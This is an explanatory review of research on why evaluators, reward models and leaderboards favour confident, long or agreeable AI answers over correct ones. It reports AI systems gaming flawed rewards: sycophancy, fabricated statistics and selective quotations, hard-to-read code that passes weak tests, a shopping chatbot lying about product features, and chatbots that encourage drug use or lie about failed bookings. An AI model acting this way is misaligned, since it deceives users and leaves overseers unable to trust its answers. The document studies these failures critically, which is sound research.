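Shaw and Nave's second experiment compared people working with and without a time limit. They gave 485 people the same kind of puzzles and the same chatbot, which was correct on some puzzles and wrong on others. A countdown gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle, while the other 257 had as long as they liked. Each person also did one puzzle without the chatbot, to measure how much the time limit hurt people's own reasoning.

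Without the chatbot, 46.9% of people with unlimited time got the puzzle right, compared with 32.6% of those with 30 seconds. But the extra time did not help people reject wrong advice. Once they had opened the chat, people with unlimited time followed wrong advice 74.6% of the time, and people with 30 seconds followed it 72.3% of the time.

The third experiment changed people's motivation instead. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback. The table shows how often people in all three experiments followed the chatbot's advice, counting only puzzles on which they opened the chat.

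| Shaw and Nave's participants | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

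The time limit reduced how often people followed correct advice much more than how often they followed wrong advice. Hurrying may make people less selective, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave also counted timeouts as incorrect answers, which may account for part of the drop.

Extra time helped modestly for the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, they solved 20.4% of the puzzles with unlimited time and 12.1% with 30 seconds. Even 20.4% is less than half the share that people solved with unlimited time and no chatbot.

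One explanation is that people with unlimited time did not use it to check. Someone doing puzzles for a fixed payment has good reason to accept a plausible answer and move on, whether or not there is a time limit. When pay and feedback gave people a reason to check, the share who rejected wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

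Shaw and Nave's experiment doesn't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, from which people quickly learned that the chatbot made mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money alone, paying 10 cents for a correct answer, deducting 10 cents for a wrong one and paying nothing for declining to answer. In their third experiment, people with access to AI asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.44 when it wasn't. They got 17% right with money and 10% without. People without AI did much better, at 33% and 28%. Money alone therefore seems to help, but less than Shaw and Nave's result for money and feedback together might suggest. The sums were small, though, and the questions were film trivia, which is harder to work out for oneself than a puzzle.

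People may read quickly because they have little time or because they make little effort, and on these puzzles effort mattered more. If the same is true of annotators, giving them more time per answer would help little unless they also had a reason to use it. Paying them for accuracy and promptly telling them which errors they had missed might help more.

The result may not hold for long documents. The chatbot gave a single number with a short rationale, and a person could find the mistake with half a minute of arithmetic. Nobody can read a 20-page report in 30 seconds, let alone check it, so a longer limit could make a large difference. Participants also had to type a question to the chatbot within the 30 seconds, so the experiment did not isolate reading time.

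### Verification tools and stated confidence

A tool that makes checking easier might help readers who won't otherwise make the effort. Liao and Sundar built one into their health experiment to let people check whether evidence supported the chatbot's reply. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group could click a button to check the information, and a third had to click it before going on. A fourth group had no way to verify.

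McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the icon alone did not lower it. People who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of the participants checked when doing so was optional.

People who choose to check may already be more sceptical than those who don't, so the required button is the fairer test of the tool itself. Even then, the experiment made checking unusually easy. Participants had one answer to check and could reach the evidence with a click, while the manager with the growth figure has no such button. Every reply was also false, so we can't tell from the experiment whether verifying makes people better judges or only more distrustful.

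An optional tool can also do little for people who never open it. If half of readers check and catch every false claim while the others carry on as before, b falls by half at best. It falls by less if those who check were already catching most errors. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split among people searching with a chatbot. Some always checked its answers and others never did, and people kept relying on the chatbot despite having fact-checking tools. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate.

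*When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) examined two other aids: a statement of the AI's confidence and a list of sources. It used eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, covering questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. People considered sources crucial but worried about their reliability and the effort of checking them. They also disagreed widely about what a statement of confidence means.

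In the experiment, both aids changed people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. A hurried reader usually never learns this and relies on the first impression. Sources can then make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens them. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever aid accompanied them. This is consistent with the ginger result, because people can be wary of medical answers in general and still find a friendly one more credible than a stiff one.

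Stated confidence is more useful when it tracks the model's chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues tested this using ratings they had already collected. They kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers don't need to make any extra effort to benefit, but the model's wording has to reflect its internal probability, and graders have to avoid marking answers down for expressing uncertainty.

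In the multiple-choice experiments, the matched wording did not help people choose better answers themselves. They could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to replace it.

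## What preference votes and reward models favour

When an annotator misses an error in an answer, the mistake can carry over into a chatbot's training rather than misleading only one reader. Studies of annotators' votes, reward models and public leaderboards have found that qualities other than correctness raise an answer's score in all three.

### Errors that raters overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd-workers rate 900 texts for overall quality and another group mark which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A regression of the ratings on the errors estimated how much each kind of error lowered the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while factual errors and misreporting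 the prompt lowered them much less.

A second experiment suggests that the raters often didn't notice factual errors, though they may also have cared little about them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowd-workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in the assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, probably because the cautious ones were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowd-workers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the normal ones.

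Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. The hidden instructions changed the tone directly, and the cautious answers got the worst ratings, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because good answers sound more assertive. There is weaker evidence that training raises ratings by making models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality, but the models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

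Crowd-workers agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though they missed many of them. Developers often check the quality of annotation by measuring agreement, which can't reveal a mistake that most annotators make. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern that annotators working under the same demanding conditions may all shift their judgements in the same direction, which comparing those judgements won't reveal. The paper is a proposal for how to audit annotation, and the size of the effect is unknown.

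In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) gave evaluators answers with deliberate flaws, which avoided disputes over what counts as an error. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can spot a short answer or a grammatical mistake on a quick read, but they usually need some knowledge or checking to find a factual error.

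### Agreement with the user's mistakes

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression used these labels to predict which answer the annotator had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

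They also tested 266 misconceptions. To make the false replies as persuasive as they could, they generated 4,096 replies endorsing each misconception and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. They then compared these replies with true ones, using the preference model from Claude 2's training. It scored the false reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

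Crowd-workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't account for their mistakes, and some of the false replies must have been more appealing or more convincing. They had no access to the internet or fact-checking tools, so the result applies to anyone who doesn't check, whether because they are in a hurry or have no means of checking.

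Sharma and colleagues also used a preference model to select the highest-scoring of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's opinion and repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be its only source.

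*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore seems to be concentrated in certain topics and kinds of request, and an average over a whole dataset can hide it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested for it separately on each prompt. It used public reward models to score 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then compared the average scores of the two groups.

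### How much of the reward is length

A longer answer can be more informative, but it also takes longer to check. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions; RLCD, which contains automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies; and Stack, which contains upvotes on technical questions.

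To measure how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer answers, researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared the rewards before and after RLHF within each group. On WebGPT, the total reward rose by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the answers said and gave the highest reward to answers of a target length. The win rates in the table are against the model before RLHF, as judged by language models.

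| Dataset | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate with the normal reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |

Even if the judges favoured long answers, that can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers with the original model and picked the longest, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the model with the length-only reward. They suspect that the drift penalty kept that model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to write more. Rewarding length can therefore improve answers in some respects, at least according to an AI judge.

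The reward models learned little from some of the data. On WebGPT, the standard reward model predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a 0.72 correlation with answer length. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. A different change to the training reduced the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy, so a reward model can rely less on length than the standard one did.

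### Reward models in 2026

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overdone it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. A reward model unaffected by length would rank each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. The older model favoured the long correct answers, but it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one when the two were of similar length. Several of the newer models were more likely to rank the wrong answer first when the correct one was long.

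The bias against doubt was more consistent. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer had this opening and the wrong one didn't, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Training on such scores rewards a chatbot for leaving out its doubts, including the accurate ones that helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

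Users' opinions affected the scores even when the reward model could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models scored the wrong answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time. The older model did worst, but one of the recent ones reached 58%.

Fein and colleagues could correct some of these biases without retraining. Much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for agreement with false claims, they found a direction in a model's activations that represents hedging. They then removed that component before the model computed its score. With p as the direction (scaled to length 1) and h as the activation, the corrected activation is

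h − (p · h)p

After this correction, the reward models tended to favour direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, and hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. They evidently contained some information about how reliable their rankings were, which the bias against hedging had hidden. The same method reduced the length bias but could not remove agreement with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

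Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure towards the others. For example, if a penalty stops a chatbot from gaining reward by writing longer answers, the chatbot may gain it by sounding confident or agreeing with the user.

*One Bias After Another* tests openly available reward models, mostly on questions with known answers. The reward models behind commercial chatbots may have different biases. Fein and colleagues also didn't train chatbots to see which biases the chatbots would pick up.

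### Language models as judges

Using a language model with a rubric instead of a reward model doesn't remove the incentive to write at length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on criteria met by including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria. Criteria met by leaving something out showed no such pattern, but they had too little weight to offset the others, so answers grew longer during training. The museum rubric that Lambert reprints would probably have a similar effect, since an extra paragraph can add intrigue or another culture, while a false detail lowers the score only slightly.

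AI judges also favour longer answers when they compare chatbots. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts a popular test of this kind by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. The adjustment raised the test's correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, from 0.94 to 0.98, so the AI judge had probably favoured length more than people did. The adjusted test is a better substitute for human votes, but not necessarily a better measure of correctness.

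When Wu and Aji had judges score qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall verdict, language models became significantly better at judging factual accuracy. Crowd-workers did not improve significantly, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether the claims were true.

### How Chatbot Arena corrects for style

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength β and estimates the chance that A beats B as

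σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In August 2024 the organisation behind the site, LMSYS, added style to this regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four measures: the length of an answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The estimate becomes

σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

where z holds the differences in style between the two answers and γ holds the weights that the regression finds for them. For length, the difference is

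(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a comparison of 20 and 40 tokens than in one of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put all four differences on a common scale.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold passages (0.019). If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, an advantage of one unit on this scale raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

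The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top two models kept their places, so style was not the main reason for their lead. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell behind much larger ones. On hard prompts, Grok-2-mini dropped from 5th to 13th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

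High ranks are valuable to developers, and some have tuned models to win votes. In April 2025 the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Willison points out that some of the paper's authors had submitted competing models themselves. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing depends on leaderboards influencing the models that companies build, and Llama 4 is one documented case of this.

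In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emotional tone and the number of emojis to Arena's regression. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the default text ranking used style control in late October 2026. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without this correction. The search ranking went back to the ordinary regression by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 Arena began correcting some votes for two other biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in a conversation.

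Arena now uses more than votes. Its ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, also takes into account whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or have to retry. These signals measure how people act on an answer, but someone can still download a spreadsheet with a mistake in it. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index that covers failures such as unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion".

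### Useful presentation and empty polish

People who vote for longer or better organised answers may be right to do so. A worked solution is longer than a bare result and easier to check, and a list can save time. LMSYS acknowledges that its correction can't settle this, because answers that reason step by step may be both longer and better. If so, controlling for length underrates them.

Removing the preference for longer answers can also do harm. Several of Fein and colleagues' newer reward models penalised correct answers for their length, and a uniform length penalty can remove useful content.

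An experiment can test whether polish helps people judge answers or only makes them more likely to approve, by showing them right and wrong answers in plain and polished versions. Suppose people accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones in plain form. Useful headings might change these figures to 90% and 30%, because readers find the important step sooner. Empty polish might raise them to 90% and 50%. If the model is right 60% of the time, overall approval is 64% for the plain answers, 66% with useful headings and 74% with empty polish. Empty polish would therefore win more votes than useful headings, even though the headings make people better judges.

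No study of people has tested headings in quite this way, but some come close. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, longer explanations acted as empty polish, raising people's confidence without improving their judgement. Hosking and colleagues independently checked answers for errors and found fewer factual errors in those written in complex language, so some preference for complexity would have been reasonable. But assertive answers made raters miss more errors.

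In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, corrections with reasons did much better than those without. Penalising every extra sentence would have made the true answers less competitive.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in spring 2025 partly on users' immediate reactions, recorded as clicks. It believes that this new signal, together with training changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial on its own.

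The small trial that persuaded OpenAI to release the update relied on similar measures, including thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward agreeable answers during training, they are likely to do the same in a trial, so such a trial is a poor check on the training signal. OpenAI's other behavioural tests also looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy in models due for release.

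OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. Two days later, it concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. The next day, it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block launches over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials look good.

The company published no comparison with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unknown how much the clicks contributed to the problem. It also did not report that factual errors had become harder to notice.

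OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when a user later regrets taking impulsive advice, because later feedback can reflect that regret. It would help less with the 5% growth figure, since the manager might never recalculate it and could stay satisfied for years.

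## An experiment on training with flawed feedback, and its disputed replication

Wen and colleagues paid people to judge answers that the same models gave to two kinds of task before and after RLHF. Their paper, published in 2025 at the machine learning conference ICLR, reported that RLHF made the models better at persuading people but hardly any better at the tasks. A later re-examination of the code found serious faults in the training.

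### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages, most over 3,500 words. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four possible answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the collection's tests for that problem.

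The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2 for the passages and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Each first learned by imitation, from 531 example arguments or 2,148 example programs. RLHF then trained this starting version further, using one of three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (passages).** A reward model predicted how people would judge an answer and its argument. It learned from judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected from evaluators with no time limit.
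- **General reward (passages).** A reward model learned from 38,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which cover prompts of every kind.
- **Programming reward.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the starting version passed most often.

The programming reward imitates the people in the pilot study, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

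### What the evaluators accepted

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge answers about the passages, and gave them three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged both versions of the model on 250 questions from each collection, without knowing which version had produced an answer. Nobody judged the same question twice.

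The evaluators were unusually careful. After a trial round, Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 students for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. They also paid more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 on the passages).

| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
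| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on the programs. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, roughly 100 in each case. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

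The approval and error figures also show which answers gained approval. If correctness stays the same, accepting one more wrong answer raises both approval and error, while accepting one more right answer raises approval and lowers error. As a share of all answers, therefore,

rise in wrong answers accepted = (rise in approval + rise in error) / 2

This accounts for 8.4 of the 9.4 points with the general reward, and for the whole rise on the programs. With the task-specific reward, it accounts for 10.8 points, more than the total rise of 6.0, so the readers must also have accepted fewer right answers than before. Better explanations of right answers can't account for these results.

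The error rate rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and 90% of the students, so a few gullible evaluators can't account for the increases. The evaluators didn't make less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

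Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. The effect therefore seems to come from what the training rewarded rather than from more training alone.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

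On the passages, both versions made up evidence, but the starting version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In a question about open-access journals, the trained version supported a wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The reader agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

The trained version also stuck to one answer, whereas the starting version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. The trained version's mistakes about cause and effect were subtler. Some of its arguments quoted real fragments of the passage selectively, so looking up the quotation didn't expose the problem.

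Wrong programs from the starting version typically failed the first test a student wrote, while wrong programs from the trained version could pass all three to five. In one case, the trained version's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting version's passed 58.3%, yet the student caught the mistake only in the starting version's program. That program had a clear structure, and the error was easy to find in one short function. The trained version's program had tangled loops and conditions, so the student relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

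More generally, the trained version's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They also had fewer of the obvious faults that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The programs became harder to read, so polish does not explain why their errors became harder to catch.

None of this requires the model to think about evaluators, because training that rewards passing two easy tests will favour programs that pass easy tests, including the ones people write. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's activations. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage code, but on their own model it was little better than guessing. That would fit a learned habit, although one failed detector can't rule out that the model had some internal sign of its errors.

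### The re-examination

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, began as an attempt to build on the experiment. They ran the code for the passages with the general reward and got the same pattern as the original paper, with the reward rising during training and accuracy falling slightly. But a trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting version already chose B 88.5% of the time.

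The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified them as insufficient in about 86–88% of cases.

The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the chatbot's argument, but none of the passage. Wen and colleagues don't discuss this. A table in the paper's appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the chatbot's, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

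In the approval model, the reward for accuracy depends on a − b, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A grader without the passage can barely tell them apart. The chatbot had only a tenth of the passage, so it also had little chance of becoming more accurate, and almost the only way it could earn more reward was to become more convincing. It was right about 52% of the time before training and 50% after, which is what guessing would achieve with two options.

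Chandna and colleagues then made three changes:

1. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in a whole passage.
2. They gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full passage.
3. They changed the prompts. The chatbot now had to reason before choosing an answer, and the reward model's instructions warned against trusting quotations that did not match the passage.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

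To isolate the effect of the full passages, they kept the new model and prompts but again gave the chatbot the shortened passages and the reward model no passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passages accounted for most of the improvement. But training no longer produced reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as reward rising while accuracy falls.

That second result doesn't fit their summary, where they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. In this run the information was still missing but the reward hacking was gone, so the new model or the new prompts must have made a difference. They did not test the two changes separately. The prompts are a plausible explanation, because the original model had relied on invented quotations and the new prompts warned against them.

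Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues reported, because it requires accuracy to fall. A model can mislead people without becoming less accurate if it keeps guessing while its arguments become more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be. They could be just as convincing as the original ones, but the corrected model, which is wrong 28% of the time, would make fewer of them than a model that guesses and is wrong 50% of the time. If readers accepted 70% of the mistakes from either model, about 20% of all the corrected model's answers would be both wrong and accepted (0.28 × 0.70), compared with about 35% for the guessing model (0.50 × 0.70).

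They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the passage. Each run of the corrected experiment took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the group had a small computing budget.

The programming experiment had milder faults, and Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model either. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model could write dense code simply to fit the limit, regardless of evaluators, so the limit may explain part of the loss of readability. It is less clear how the limit would help wrong programs pass the students' tests. In the version posted on 1 December 2025, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs.

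### The original authors' reply

That version included a reply from some of the original authors. They said the reward models were flawed by design, because the experiment was meant to show what happens when supervision is flawed. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly, so they still considered its deception of human readers unintended.

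They defended leaving out the passage by saying that it imitates real judges, who don't have time to check a long document for every answer. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still do this.

A reward model without the passage resembles some real judges, since many annotators approve answers about documents they haven't read. It is less like a hurried judge who has the passage, as the evaluators in the human study did. A reader with three minutes can still look up a name or a quotation, while the reward model has nothing to check an answer against.

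The comparison also doesn't explain why the chatbot had only the start of the passage. The experiment combined two separate problems, a hurried judge and a chatbot that couldn't see the whole passage. In ordinary use, people who ask about a document usually supply all of it.

The reply also changes how the experiment should be described. The paper contrasted its "standard RLHF pipeline" with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited, but the reply calls the experiment a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. Such experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but they reveal little about how often it happens in normal training.

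### Which conclusions survive

The faults were in the training, so the results from human evaluators still hold. The evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting ones. They didn't know which model they were judging, were paid for accuracy, and could read the full passage or run the program.

A more limited version of the main conclusion also still holds. If the grader can't check an answer and the model has little chance of getting it right, training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, even though nobody rewards deception directly. In the experiment, tricks learned from a reward model worked on people who had much more information than the reward model. Before then, it was possible that such tricks would look absurd to a person.

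This evidence does not support the claim that standard RLHF has this effect. In the one case that Chandna and colleagues corrected, training made the model more accurate. The size of the effect on the passages is also a poor guide to commercial chatbots, because their developers would normally treat a missing document as a fault and fix it. The programming result is more credible because real developers do use incomplete tests, but the experiment still needs to be repeated without the cut-off descriptions and the length limit.

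The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of haste. The limits of three and ten minutes applied only when people tested the finished models, and Wen and colleagues never varied them. With an hour for each passage, readers might have caught most of the mistakes, or hardly any more than they did. The task-specific reward came from people with no time limit, so hurried judging can't explain its flaws. Chatbot Arena's voters may well have been in a hurry, but they were voting on other questions, and the reward model trained on their votes scored arguments about passages it never received.

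### When the model has the facts

In *RLHS*, which removes one of these problems, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers choosing among three products. The chatbot always had the full table of prices and features, while the shopper had to ask about features. Another language model played the shopper and chose which of two conversations it preferred.

When the training relied on the shopper's immediate reaction, satisfaction rose steadily but the real value of the advice fell. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. None of the three televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did, even though its table contained the correct information.

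As a simple remedy, Liang and colleagues told the simulated shopper whether the purchase had met its needs before it judged the conversation. They then compared training with and without this information in a study with 200 people.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate reactions | Trained on reactions after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
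| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. The study didn't include the chatbot from before either kind of training, so the figures don't show how much harm training on immediate reactions did by itself. But in the simulations, the value of the advice fell during that training.

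More time would not have helped these shoppers, because the features were hidden from them. The experiment therefore tests the theorem by Lang and colleagues more directly than it tests the effect of quick reading.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports a marketplace experiment in which RLHF raised satisfaction. More than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top rating. The model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements, and used more empty rhetoric and vague wording.

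### Training on simulated users

Carroll, one of the critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment, had already studied a related danger. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Chandna and colleagues accept that such feedback can encourage misleading behaviour. The GPT-4o update was later a real example of a chatbot trained partly on users' clicks.

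Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They let it talk to simulated users, kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained on those and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four settings:

- A chatbot offering therapy-like conversations encouraged users to do the harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs.
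- A chatbot giving advice played down the risks of a harmful action that a user was considering.
- A chatbot answering political questions agreed with users' views, however extreme.
- A booking assistant lied about failed bookings.

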